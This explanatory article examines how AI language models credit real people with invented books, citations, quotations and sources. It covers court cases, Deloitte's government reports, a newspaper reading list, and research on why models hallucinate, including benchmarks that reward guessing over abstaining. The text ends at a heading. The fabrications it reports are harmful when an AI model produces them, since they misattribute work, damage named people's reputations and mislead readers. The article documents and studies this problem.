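# False attribution by AI models: harm to the people named

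## What false attribution is and whom it affects

AI language models sometimes produce references, book titles and quotations that carry the name of a real person who had nothing to do with them. People copy this output into papers, newspapers and books, and from there it can spread into the databases that track who has written what.

A small example comes from computing education, which studies how people learn to program. A paper from 2025 or 2026 cites *Programming Is Hard* by Becker, Luxton-Reilly and colleagues (2022) with the correct title, conference and DOI (the permanent identifier a publisher registers for a document). But instead of the six people who wrote it, the reference names three other people, all prominent in the field, who published nothing together in 2023, the year the reference gives. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, found the error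 while checking reference lists from the field's main venues, and they think the three scholars are probably unaware of it. Paul Denny, Andrew Luxton-Reilly and James Prather, who helped to find it, are also among the six people omitted.

Denny and colleagues did not see how the citing authors compiled their list. They attribute the entry to a language model because of the kind of error it contains. The timing is also consistent with this, since they searched back to 2021 but found verified cases only in 2025 and 2026.

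A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text which words tend to follow others, and it writes by adding one likely word after another. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. References follow a strict pattern, so a model can produce a well-formed one even when the publication does not exist. A false statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination.

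*CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for reference-checking tools, defines a reference as a hallucination if no single authoritative source matches all its essential details (title, authors, link or identifier, venue and year). The computing-education entry meets this definition because its title and DOI are real, but no record joins them to those three names. Denny and colleagues use a stricter definition. They count a reference only if it contains details they can show to be false and repeated manual searches find no valid record, so a reference that only omits details does not count.

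False attribution means presenting a work, quotation or source as coming from a real person or outlet that did not produce it, so it covers more than bad references. The named person is the real person credited with the invented work or words, or accused in an invented source.

### Four forms

An invented reference cites a publication that does not exist. In *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, a feature for *Nature*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) examine one that an AI model generated during a 2025 study. The listed authors are real researchers, and the co-authors have published with the first author before. The title reuses words from their real titles. The volume number fits the year, and the page range fits the volume. The DOI starts like the cited journal's real DOIs but does not resolve.

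False attribution also affects novelists. In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list whose first item was a nonexistent novel attributed to the novelist Isabel Allende, as Axios reported in *Chicago paper's "reading list" full of fake, likely AI-generated titles* (2025).

A wrong-author reference, such as the computing-education entry, credits a real publication to people who did not write it and leaves out people who did. Of the 30 hallucinated references that Denny and colleagues verified, 17 joined a real title to at least some false author names, and seven of those also listed at least one correct author. A reader who recognises the title and one of the names has little reason to check the other names.

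An invented quotation attributes to a real person words that she never said or wrote. It is harder to prove than a bad reference. IBJ's *Major newspapers ran summer reading list with book titles made up* reports that readers of the supplement that carried the reading list found quotations they could not trace online. But a genuine remark to a reporter may leave no trace online either, and sometimes only the speaker can confirm whether she said it.

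The last form is an invented source, such as a news article, court record or official, that someone cites to support an accusation against a real person. After US Border Patrol agents killed a nurse in January 2026, a false rumour spread on Facebook that he had lost his job over misconduct. The rumour cited an "executive director" called Elena Vasquez. No such director exists, and 404 Media's *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing* explains that language models produce that name unusually often for fictional experts. The name suggests that a model helped create the rumour but does not prove it, and the article gives no other evidence that one did.

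### What falls outside

Writers also cite real sources for claims those sources do not make. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts such errors into nine categories, including altered numbers, reversed findings and narrow results stretched into general ones. The problem is old and common. A 2015 review of the medical literature, which the paper cites, put the total rate of quotation errors at 25.4%, with major errors at 11.9%. A scholar whose findings others misreport has a real grievance, which overlaps with that of someone whom a model has misquoted. Unlike an invented publication, though, hers exists, so anyone who opens it can see the mismatch.

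One case can fall on both sides of this line. In *Authorship and Involuntary Attribution*, an essay first published in 2024, the legal sociologist Kristin Bergtora Sandvik describes checking how a chapter in an edited volume had used her work. The bibliography listed a journal article of hers, with volume and page range, that she had never written. The quotations were genuine, but they came from a different paper she had written with a colleague, which the chapter did not credit for them.

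When a model invents an expert, it may not be naming a real person at all. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, prompted twenty versions of the Claude, GPT and Gemini models for fictional experts and found that each family often reuses a few names. One Claude version from May 2025 produced "Elena Vasquez" in about two thirds of its answers to prompts for a single expert. They then searched Zenodo, an open repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, for two journals that do not exist, and found 1,655 records attributed to those journals. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 records. Brzozowski and Chung found no person with the stated name in the stated field and institution in any of the cases they document.

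Some invented references are harmless to individuals for the same reason. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), a study of fabricated citations at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, includes one credited to "John Smith and Jane Doe". But an invented name can also belong to real people. Brzozowski and Chung point out that there are real people called Elena Vasquez. An employer who searches for one of them could presumably find the fake papers. An invented expert can also affect a real person by accusing them, as in the Facebook rumour.

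Deliberate impersonation differs in that a human picks the name. In December 2023 the *Global International Journal of Innovative Research* published an article under the name of Diomidis Spinellis, a professor in Athens and Delft, who had neither written nor submitted it. Spinellis (2025), in *False authorship*, downloaded the journal's whole website and examined the 53 articles with the fewest citations in their text. He judged at least 48 of them to be AI-generated. Several carried the names of scholars at well-known universities, two of whom had died years earlier. In his view, the publisher wanted the names to give the journal credibility. A language model probably wrote the text, but a person chose the false attribution. This changes what one can reasonably ask of the model's developer, though it may change very little for the victim.

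### From the model to the person named

Naddaf and Quill report the case of Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse who studies fabricated papers. Early in 2026, Google Scholar alerted him that a paper in the *International Dental Journal* had cited him. He did not recognise the reference. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but it gave *Nature* as the journal, and its DOI did not lead to the preprint.

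The developer in this case was OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The users were Brett Duane and his co-authors, who had asked ChatGPT to help find references for their dental paper. Duane said that a corrupted citation from the model had slipped in during drafting and did not affect the paper's conclusions. The publisher was the journal, which printed the reference, and the database was Google Scholar, which picked it up. Anyone who used the paper's bibliography was a reader. The last person in the chain was Cabanac, the person named. He reported the reference in January on PubPeer, a site where researchers comment on published papers, and the journal corrected it in March.

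Developers can make such errors less likely, but not eliminate them, by adding retrieval, which means having the model search the web or a database and base its answer on what it finds. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search, the title and lead author of each of 931 real papers and asked for the full reference. Only 50.9% of the answers were right in every detail. Some errors were isolated slips in formatting or numbers, such as a wrong page number, which don't credit anyone with work they didn't do. In other answers the author, title and venue were all wrong, so the model had in effect cited a different work. Newer models have since overtaken the three tested.

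Search can also mislead, because the web already contains references to works that do not exist. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian Aaron Tay (2025) describes asking the free version of ChatGPT to locate one such work. ChatGPT replied that the paper existed and offered as evidence a page from another journal that only cited it.

A citation database, such as Google Scholar or OpenAlex, counts how often works are cited. According to Tay, the database collects publications, extracts their reference lists, tries to match each reference to a work it already holds, and adds up the matches. When a reference matches nothing, OpenAlex appears to leave it out, while Google Scholar may create an entry from the reference alone. Sandvik found the nonexistent article attributed to her on Google Scholar, listed with one citation.

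The number of steps between an AI model's output and its readers varies. The summer reading list went from its writer, Marco Buscaglia, to the syndicator King Features and then to two newspapers, the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer. Fortune (2025) reports that Buscaglia used AI and did not check its output. When someone asks a chatbot about a neighbour, the user is the only reader, and no editor reviews the answer first.

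In nearly all these cases the named person takes no part in the exchange. Cabanac found out from an automatic alert, Sandvik while browsing, and Spinellis when a colleague asked him to summarise the article attributed to him for a newsletter. The three scholars in the computing-education entry may never have found out. Public cases therefore probably overrepresent people who follow their own citations or have attentive colleagues, and they give little indication of how many others there are.

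### What is at stake

Several interests are in play, and they do not all belong to the named person.

- Reputation: others may judge a person by shoddy work she never did, or believe an accusation with nothing behind it.
- Control over one's own record: an invented title or quotation can commit a person to a view she does not hold.
- Accurate credit: a reader who trusts the computing-education entry credits three people with the work of six others.
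- Time: Sandvik searched her old files, wrote to the journal and had the book's editor question the chapter's author.
- Readers' trust: people lean on a respected name as a reason to believe a claim, and here the reason is false.

The harm to any one person is often slight. Sandvik calls her own case presumptively harmless, since she might well have used the title herself, and an extra publication can even flatter its supposed author. But she feared that if she kept quiet, someone might later accuse her of faking the article to pad her record, and she asks how a junior researcher with no established body of work could prove otherwise. She could get answers quickly from the journal, the editor and the author, and she could write about the affair in public. Scholars who are on short contracts, study a war or come from a country in conflict may not be able to do the same. Local authorities could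 also refuse a field researcher access because of a false title that sounds political.

Correcting a false attribution does not always undo the damage. Copies of the reference remain in circulation after an erratum, and Spinellis notes that if a journal retracts a fake article, the retraction also attaches to the innocent person named as its author.

A colleague of Sandvik's told her that the false attribution was falsification of data, and a crime against scholarship more than against her. On that view, her consent would not make it acceptable. That seems right about the harm to readers, but Sandvik can be harmed too. A journal could correct its pages and still leave her to deal with whatever the database shows under her name.

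### Phantom references before language models

Invented references existed before AI models. Pieter Kroonenberg, a Dutch statistician, was reading a journal's instructions for authors when he noticed a reference to an article on scientific writing, apparently by his former colleague John van de Geer. The name was one letter off ("Van der Geer"), and he could not find the article anywhere. *The mystery of the phantom reference* (Harzing and Kroonenberg, 2017) explains that the publisher Elsevier had made the article up to show authors how to format a reference. By October 2017, the database Web of Science listed 398 publications that cited it.

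Nearly 90% of these were conference papers. Anne-Wil Harzing worked out that conference organisers had sent authors a template containing the sample reference, and that some authors had replaced the rest of the text but left the reference in. About forty of the citing papers had appeared in established journals, and a few cited the phantom reference to support statements about subjects such as semiconductors or blood pressure. She had only a hunch about how it got into those papers, involving numbered references and a software bug. By November 2020, two years before ChatGPT, Google Scholar showed 1,180 citations, according to a page at Rutgers (2020).

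Those citations all come from one made-up reference that people copied without checking. The name in it closely resembled a real scholar's, apparently by accident. A language model can invent a new reference for every request, using the names of people who really work on the subject.

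## How a language model comes to credit a real person with invented work

Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for recent academic papers on RFM analysis, which companies use to rank customers by how recently they bought something, how often they buy and how much they spend. GPT-4.1 returned an article that does not exist, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", and credited it to Chitturi, Raghunathan, Sciandra and Sikora. It dated the article 2010 and placed it in a real journal, the *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice*, volume 12, issue 1, pages 1–10.

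### One reference, part by part

A model without a search tool has no list of publications to consult. It writes a reference one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the likely tokens depend on the request and what it has written so far.

The request set the topic, which made names from marketing research likely. Ravindra Chitturi and Rajagopal Raghunathan are real researchers who published a marketing paper together in 2007, so the first surname made the second a likely continuation, though GPT-4.1 gave both the wrong initials. The title opens with the same four words as a real 2005 article by Peter Fader, Bruce Hardie and Ka Lok Lee, which continues "iso-value curves for customer base analysis". GPT-4.1 continued with a blander phrase. The volume and page numbers are also plausible. The journal was on volume 9 in early 2008, so volume 12 is about right for 2010, and the first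 article of a volume would be on pages like 1–10. Only the year fits the request poorly, since Niimi had asked for recent work.

Niimi infers from the finished reference, without having observed the model's inner workings, that GPT-4.1 merged several genuine entries into one. *GhostCite* (2026), a large study of citation validity, gives a general version of the same account, in which models combine the authors, venues and technical terms most typical of a field.

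In terms of probability, the model's chance of writing a given reference is a product:

$$P(\text{reference}) = P(\text{authors} \mid \text{topic}) \times P(\text{title} \mid \text{topic, authors}) \times P(\text{journal} \mid \text{topic, authors, title}) \times \dots$$

Each factor measures how well one part fits the parts before it, not whether a publication with all these parts exists. If the model has memorised the record, the true continuation is far more likely than any other at every step, so the same process reproduces the reference correctly. Otherwise, several continuations are about equally likely, and the model still picks one.

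Small error rates also add up. If a model got each of a reference's six parts right nine times in ten, and the errors were independent, only 0.9⁶, or 53%, of its references would be fully correct. Real errors cluster, however. When Rao and Callison-Burch tested three models with web search, 83.6% of individual fields were correct and about half of the entries were fully correct. Each entry had about eight fields, so independent errors would have left fewer than a quarter fully correct. The errors cluster partly because some papers are harder to cite correctly than others. The order of writing may explain the rest, since a wrong author early on makes a wrong title and journal more likely.

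Wrong-author references arise when the model has memorised only part of a record. GPT-4.1 gave Niimi the correct title, year and first author (Xuezhe Ma) for a real machine-learning paper, "Mega: Moving average equipped gated attention", but most of the co-authors it listed were invented, and most of the paper's eight real authors were missing. In the partly wrong records, Niimi repeatedly saw the model reproduce the title, year and first author exactly and fill in the rest with plausible details.

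### Why different users receive the same invention

If a model tends to pick the most likely parts, people who ask about the same topic will often get similar inventions, and sometimes identical ones. *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* (Spennemann, 2026) examines one such case, a nonexistent article on education governance that many publications credit to two real scholars, Ben Williamson and Nelli Piattoeva. Spennemann collected 137 publications through Google and Google Scholar and compared their false references, which recombined real authors, journals, dates and keywords. Nearly 30% of the references were duplicates.

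People copying from each other could explain many of the duplicates. But Spennemann also had AI models write ten new essays on the same subject. Of the references in those essays, 9.2% were hallucinated, and one exactly matched the most common version of the phantom article. A model can evidently produce the same reference without a careless human author passing it on, although a model with web access could also have found it online. Spennemann also asked ChatGPT how it produces citations, and its answer described rebuilding them from learned patterns. That is weaker evidence, because a model's account of its own workings is generated text like any other.

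Repetition is an unreliable sign that a reference is real. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, sent the same requests to ten models, three times each, and checked the resulting references against three databases. When a model repeated a reference in at least two of its three answers, the reference could be matched to a real work 88.9% of the time. When at least three different models gave the same reference, the figure was 95.6%.

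### Facts that appear only once

Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text of an enormous collection of documents. In post-training, the developer adjusts it to follow instructions and make fewer false statements, among other things. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that pretraining creates pressure towards certain false statements even if every document in the collection is accurate.

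Their proof concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that no rule allows one to work out from other facts. The training documents may mention a celebrity's birthday thousands of times and another person's only once, in an obituary. The share of mentions that are one-offs is a good estimate, devised by Alan Turing, of how often a new document will mention a birthday that the training documents never contained. If a fifth of the mentions in training are one-offs, then about a fifth of the mentions in new text will concern unseen birthdays.

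A well-pretrained model is also roughly calibrated, meaning its probabilities match the frequencies in real text. (When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of those days.) So about a fifth of the statements it generates about birthdays must be ones that were not in its training data. Nearly all of these will be false, because the model has no way to distinguish the true ones, and for each person 364 dates are wrong and only one is right.

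Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that respond to questions and are able to answer "I don't know". In their setting the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} \;-\; \frac{2}{|E|} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta$$

Here err is the share of responses that are false, and N is the number of training examples. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in training, divided by N. |E| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated.

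If 20 million of 100 million training examples about birthdays give a birthday that appears nowhere else, the singleton rate, sr, is 0.20. The term 2/364 is about 0.005, and the third term is about 0.015. For a perfectly calibrated model δ is zero, so at least 18% of its responses will be false. With only a million examples and the same singleton rate, the third term grows to 0.118 and the minimum drops below 8%. The bound is close to the best possible for large collections, because Kalai and colleagues also show that there is a calibrated model whose error rate in the first example would be at most about 20.1%.

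The bound weakens as δ grows, so it does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" never states a falsehood, but it is very badly calibrated. Post-training can move a model partway toward this behavior. OpenAI's summary of the research, *why language models hallucinate*, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain.

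The original proof also relies on assumptions about the statements a model has not seen. One version assumes only that they are all equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, points out that this version guarantees nothing once the training collection is too large compared with the number of unseen statements. Kalai and Vempala avoid this problem by also assuming that all unseen statements have the same expected frequency in real text. Both assumptions suit birthdays better than scholarly references, where a model can infer that a marketing scholar is more likely than a chemist to have written an article on customer data.

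### Why publications should be an easier case

According to Kalai and Vempala, the birthday argument does not show that pretraining makes invented references unavoidable. Authors and institutions want people to notice their work, so even an uncited article tends to appear on a CV, a university web page and several indexes. Few publications appear only once in the training data, perhaps only those from the last few days before collection ended. The singleton rate for publications should therefore be low, in which case the bound requires few errors or none.

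Language models have invented many references. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that the cause may be how models store information. A neural network stores what it has learned in a fixed set of numerical parameters used for every subject, and it is a less reliable record of titles and authors than an ordinary database built from the same documents. The researchers did not test this explanation.

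Niimi's main experiment is consistent with it. Niimi asked GPT-4.1, without web search, to recommend five papers on each of twenty computer-science topics, then checked all 100 records by hand against Google Scholar, scoring each 2 if every detail was right, 1 if the paper existed but some details were wrong, and 0 if there was no such paper. Nineteen of the papers did not exist. Judging by the average scores, only about 17 of the other 81 records were correct in every detail.

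Accuracy rose with the number of citations a paper had received. Records above the median of 818 citations scored 1.245 on average, and the rest scored 0.725. This comparison exaggerates the effect because nonexistent papers have no citations. The nineteen invented papers presumably all fell into the lower group, which would average about 1.16 without them. A second analysis used only the 81 real papers and compared each generated record with the genuine one. Similarity rose steadily with the logarithm of the citation count (a correlation of 0.75), and above about 1,000 citations, GPT-4.1 reproduced the details almost word for word.

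Citations are a rough stand-in for how often a paper appears in the training data, and 100 records from one model in one discipline can't establish a general threshold. But recall kept improving up to about a thousand citations. If a model needed to see a paper only twice to memorise it, errors would already be rare at a few dozen. The pattern also suggests that the people most exposed are those whose names appear often enough to be a likely choice for a topic, but whose individual papers the model has not memorised.

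### Why the model answers instead of declining

When a model has no suitable reference, it may invent one instead of saying so. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests developers use to compare models. Most of these tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a model with a 10% chance of being right scores an average of 0.1 points by guessing and none by declining, so guessing never scores worse on average. Of the ten widely used tests they reviewed, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

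They propose deducting points for errors and stating the deduction in the question. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses L points, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a deduction of three points, a model should answer only if its answer is more than 75% likely to be right. A guess with a 30% chance of being right would lose 1.8 points on average.

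In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues show how the current rule penalises a more careful model. They tested four leading models from late 2025 on the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA. They then added a safeguard in which the model answers twice, compares its answers and declines if they disagree. The table gives the results, with the shares of wrong answers calculated from the published scores.

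| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard cut GPT-5's wrong answers by about two thirds, but it also lowered the share of correct answers for every model, so a developer who looked only at that share would reject it. Newer models have since replaced the four tested, and the researchers did not design the experiment to rank those four.

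Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI when they wrote the 2025 paper. In their explanation, much of the responsibility lies with the field's shared tests. Those tests do put pressure on developers, but developers choose which scores to pursue and which to advertise, and they can measure wrong answers separately.

OpenAI already had such a measure for questions about people, called PersonQA, which tests models on facts about public figures. In April 2025 the company reported PersonQA hallucination rates of 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, compared with 16% for the older o1. o3 also gave more correct answers than o1, because it made more claims overall. OpenAI has long since replaced these models.

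In 2025, Anthropic researchers studying the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that it declines by default to answer questions about people, but that a familiar name suppresses this default. A name can be familiar even when the model has stored little about the person's work. When asked for a paper by a well-known researcher, the model named a famous image-recognition paper that other people had written. The model also made up facts about a person whose name it did not recognise when the researchers artificially activated the familiarity signal. This is good evidence that the signal causes the answer, at least in that model. A well-known name therefore gives no protection against false attribution and may even make it more likely.

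### How the request changes the error rate

In Naser's audit, the share of references that he could not match to a real work depended heavily on the model and the wording of the request. The ten models, none of which had to use web search, produced 69,557 references on structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The unmatched share ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. OpenAI's small model had improved from 45.3% in an earlier version, GPT-4o-mini, while Anthropic's had worsened from 48.8%. The models were mostly small and cheap, so these rates are weak evidence about the strongest models available now.

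The true rates are probably somewhat lower than these, because when Naser had another model search the web for 75 of the supposedly invented references, eight turned out to be real. But the matching procedure gave up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and accepted a reference with 80, so a reference with the right title and year would pass even if every author were wrong. An audit like this can therefore miss references with the wrong authors, the errors that matter most to the people named or left out.

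Every model did worse when asked for "recent and influential" work than for "seminal and foundational" work. The failure rates were 74.1% and 55.0%, respectively. Both are well above the overall rates for most of the models, so the direction of the difference is more trustworthy than its size. We would expect this difference if recall depends on repetition, since older classics have had more time to collect mentions.

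Naser also asked the models about the same topics without requesting references, and their 3,030 responses contained none. He takes this to mean that the request induces the hallucination and that the model has no intrinsic tendency towards it. But asking for references is ordinary, and a model would have to decline some of those requests to answer honestly. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) had four AI systems write 36 academic-style documents under different instructions, and found that leaving out the request does not make the text reliable. Stricter citation requirements went with more invalid or inconsistent references, while documents without such requirements more often contained unsupported claims. Asking for sources can therefore replace a vague error with one attributed to a named person.

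### What web search changes

Retrieval adds the text of the documents it finds to the model's context, so the model can copy from it. If the right record is among those documents, the correct authors become by far the most likely continuation, even for a paper that has never been cited.

The model still generates the answer token by token, however, and can draw on what it learned in training instead of what it has just fetched. Rao and Callison-Burch designed their test to detect this. They divided 931 papers into three groups: highly cited papers, little-cited papers, and recent papers that were mostly published after the models' training data ended. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for highly cited ones, which suggests that search did not fully make up for gaps in what the models had learned.

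The researchers conclude that the models rely heavily on memory even when they can search. Part of the gap may simply be because search engines had not yet indexed the newest papers. The researchers' data on AI papers suggest this. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 59.7% for papers from 2025 to 34.6% for those from 2026, although its training knowledge ended before either group appeared. Under either explanation, people who publish new work are more likely to lose credit for it.

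Kalai and colleagues note that their argument about scoring also applies to models with retrieval, because a test that gives no credit for declining to respond still rewards an invented answer when the search finds nothing conclusive. A successful search can also mislead the model if the page it finds repeats a false reference. Some designs avoid much of the problem by not letting the model write the reference. In one that Tay describes, the model can output only the identifier of a document that the search found, and ordinary software fills in the names.

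## Researchers, authors and judges credited with work that does not exist

False attributions are best documented when a court, a client or a newspaper has made someone explain where the invented work came from. One of the earliest widely known cases reached a New York court in March 2023.

### Judges in *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a serving cart injured his knee on a flight. His lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a reply to the airline's motion to dismiss. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed and filed the reply on 1 March without looking up any of the cases it cited. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not find most of them. The judge, P. Kevin Castel, also searched for them and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca filed excerpts of opinions that ChatGPT had made up.

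The invented decision "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines" listed three real appeals judges as its panel and one of them, Adalberto Jordan, as its author. The clerk of Jordan's court confirmed that it had never issued the decision. In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel called the decision's legal analysis "gibberish". The decision begins as a claim over a passenger's death and turns into a different man's complaint about an overbooked flight. It also falsely states that the defendant, a real airline, filed for bankruptcy in China.

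Castel listed "potential harm to the reputation" of the judges and courts named, and of any party credited with fictional conduct. He mentioned nobody who had read the opinion and thought less of Jordan. He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, largely because they had stood by the opinions after others questioned them. They also had to write to each judge falsely named as an author, enclosing Castel's ruling and the invented opinion, according to the ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*.

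### Expert evidence in *Kohls v. Ellison*

Minnesota bans some uses of deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio) to influence elections. When two plaintiffs challenged the law in 2024, the state's attorney general submitted a declaration on the dangers of deepfakes from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor of communication. In it, Hancock cited two articles that do not exist and named the wrong authors for a third. One of the invented articles, "Deepfakes and the Illusion of Authenticity", carried the surnames of two psychologists, De keersmaecker and Roets, who have published together on fake news.

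Techdirt's *Professor Apologizes For Using Fake AI-Generated Citations* reprints Hancock's unusually detailed explanation. He had drafted bullet points with "[cite]" as a reminder to add a source later, then pasted them into GPT-4o and asked for a short paragraph. GPT-4o replaced the reminders with references, so he later found no gaps to fill. He reconstructed his prompts from memory, but the account is plausible, and the judge found it so. He knew which real articles he had meant to cite and had co-written one of them, so in that case the invented reference displaced his own work. GovTech reports that the model listed four incorrect authors for the third article.

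In *Kohls v. Ellison*, Judge Laura Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota accepted that Hancock's mistake was innocent. She still excluded his testimony in January 2025 because he had signed it under penalty of perjury. In her order, she listed harms to the time and money of the court and the other side, and to the reputation of the legal system, but did not mention harm to the scholars whose names were on the articles.

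The Volokh Conspiracy's *Androids Dreaming of Electric Sheep* (2024) describes a Google search for the invented article in which the AI-written summary treated it as real. Eugene Volokh, the law professor who runs the blog, suspected that he was partly to blame because he had quoted the reference in a post exposing it. The summary stopped appearing for him within days.

Another federal court excluded an expert's report in 2026 over hallucinated citations. NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026) reports that the plaintiff's lawyer conceded that she had helped prepare the expert reports and that two AI tools had generated the citations. The experts apparently never checked them. The court still held that the errors destroyed the expert's credibility, even though they came from his own side's lawyer.

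### Deloitte's reports in Australia and Canada

In December 2024 an Australian government department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The report, dated 4 July 2025, cost about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it attributed a book to his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford, a professor of public and constitutional law. The title sounded well outside her field, and Rudge suggested to the Associated Press (2025) that the book was a hallucination.

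On 22 August a reporter from the *Australian Financial Review* sent questions about four works. Two were books credited to Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed, though she had written blog posts with similar titles. An article credited to Carolyn Adams did not appear to exist either. The fourth was a real article by Terry Carney under a false title. Deloitte had cited it to support advice on modular system design, but according to the reporter's enquiry, which the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released, the article argues against imposing excessive conditions on welfare.

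Rudge then found an invented quotation from the judge in Amato v Commonwealth, a leading case on the "robodebt" scheme, in which the government used automated calculations to claim debts from welfare recipients. Deloitte quoted "Justice Davis" as saying that the decision-maker must have evidence of a debt, and cited paragraphs 25 and 26. Justice Jennifer Davies had issued only consent orders, which record what the parties agreed. The orders do not contain those words, or a paragraph 25 or 26. Deloitte's case number belongs to an unrelated migration case. Rudge thought this was worse than the errors about his colleagues, because Deloitte was misstating the law to a government that relied on its advice.

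Deloitte's explanation changed over the following weeks. The Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte report suspected of containing AI invented quote* (2025) reports that Deloitte at first said the content of every cited article was accurate and a few titles simply did not match. Deloitte also supplied replacement sources, including three real chapters by Burton Crawford. Janina Boughey, who co-wrote two of them, said the new sources did not support one of Deloitte's claims and gave at best general support to two others. Burton Crawford agreed, and did not believe Deloitte had merely cited the wrong publications.

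In a letter of 2 September, since released by the Department of Finance (2025), Deloitte admitted that AI tools had caused the errors. Just before publication, staff had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, an in-house tool running on OpenAI models, to shorten a summary of the Amato case and to complete and format the citations to fit a style guide. On this account, nobody asked a model to find sources, and the invented books were added while the citations were being completed and formatted.

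Some of the smaller errors fit that account. A reference-by-reference check, which the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) also released, found a paper by Miklos Vasarhelyi and Michael Alles listed under the names "Michael A Vasarhelyi and Miklos A Alles". Deloitte said the correct source for one of the citations to an invented Burton Crawford book was a piece she had written with Boughey and Lyria Bennett Moses. If that was the original source, the model turned a jointly written piece into a book by Burton Crawford alone. But formatting cannot explain why the replacement sources fitted the claims so poorly. Boughey thought that nobody had drawn the claims from reading her work.

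The department disputed one point in the letter. Its deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, wrote that Deloitte had apologised at once but had never told the department that AI was the cause. She asked Deloitte to repay the last instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11, and Deloitte agreed. The signed letter to the Department of Finance is better evidence than the unnamed source quoted in RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), who said that an internal review had found human error and reached no conclusion about AI.

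Deloitte's revised report omits the invented quotation and the dozen references to Burton Crawford's nonexistent works, and its recommendations are unchanged. It discloses the use of AI, but Deloitte told the department that the disclosure covers a department-approved tool for analysing computer code, not the tools that had garbled the citations. In a letter on 14 October, the chief executive of Deloitte in Australia apologised to the department's secretary, her staff and the government, but did not mention Burton Crawford, Adams, Carney or Davies (Deloitte, 2025).

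A month later, a similar problem emerged in a plan to address shortages of health workers, for which Newfoundland and Labrador had paid the firm's Canadian arm nearly C$1.6 million. The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* identifies at least four citations to papers that do not exist or do not appear to. Deloitte cited one, on the cost-effectiveness of a programme to retain rural nurses, to support the claim that financial incentives save money. Martha MacLeod, a retired nursing professor listed as a co-author, said that her team had studied rural nursing but "never did do a cost-effectiveness analysis" and never had the financial data for one. Gail Tomblin Murphy, credited with another, had worked with only three of her six supposed co-authors.

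Deloitte Canada stood by its recommendations but admitted to limited use of AI, according to The Independent's *Accounting watchdog to investigate Deloitte over fake citations in $1.6M healthcare report*. The professional regulator for accountants took up a complaint against the firm.

### Novelists on a summer reading list

Ten of the fifteen books on the May 2025 newspaper reading list that opened with a false Isabel Allende title did not exist. Their supposed authors included Min Jin Lee, Andy Weir, Rebecca Makkai and Percival Everett, who had just won a Pulitzer Prize. Each invented book came with a plot summary and a reason to read it. The summary for Allende's described it as her first climate novel, according to 404 Media (2025), which broke the story.

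Marco Buscaglia, who had compiled the list with AI, took responsibility for it in a Facebook post. Lee and Makkai posted denials. The novelist Pamela Erens notes in *THE VIRGINS and Some Great Company* that Makkai followed hers with a list of real books, including Erens's own. The *Chicago Sun-Times* took the list off its website and promised to apply its editorial standards to material it buys from outside. PEN America (2025) reports that the syndicator, King Features, stopped working with Buscaglia.

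### Cases where AI use is suspected

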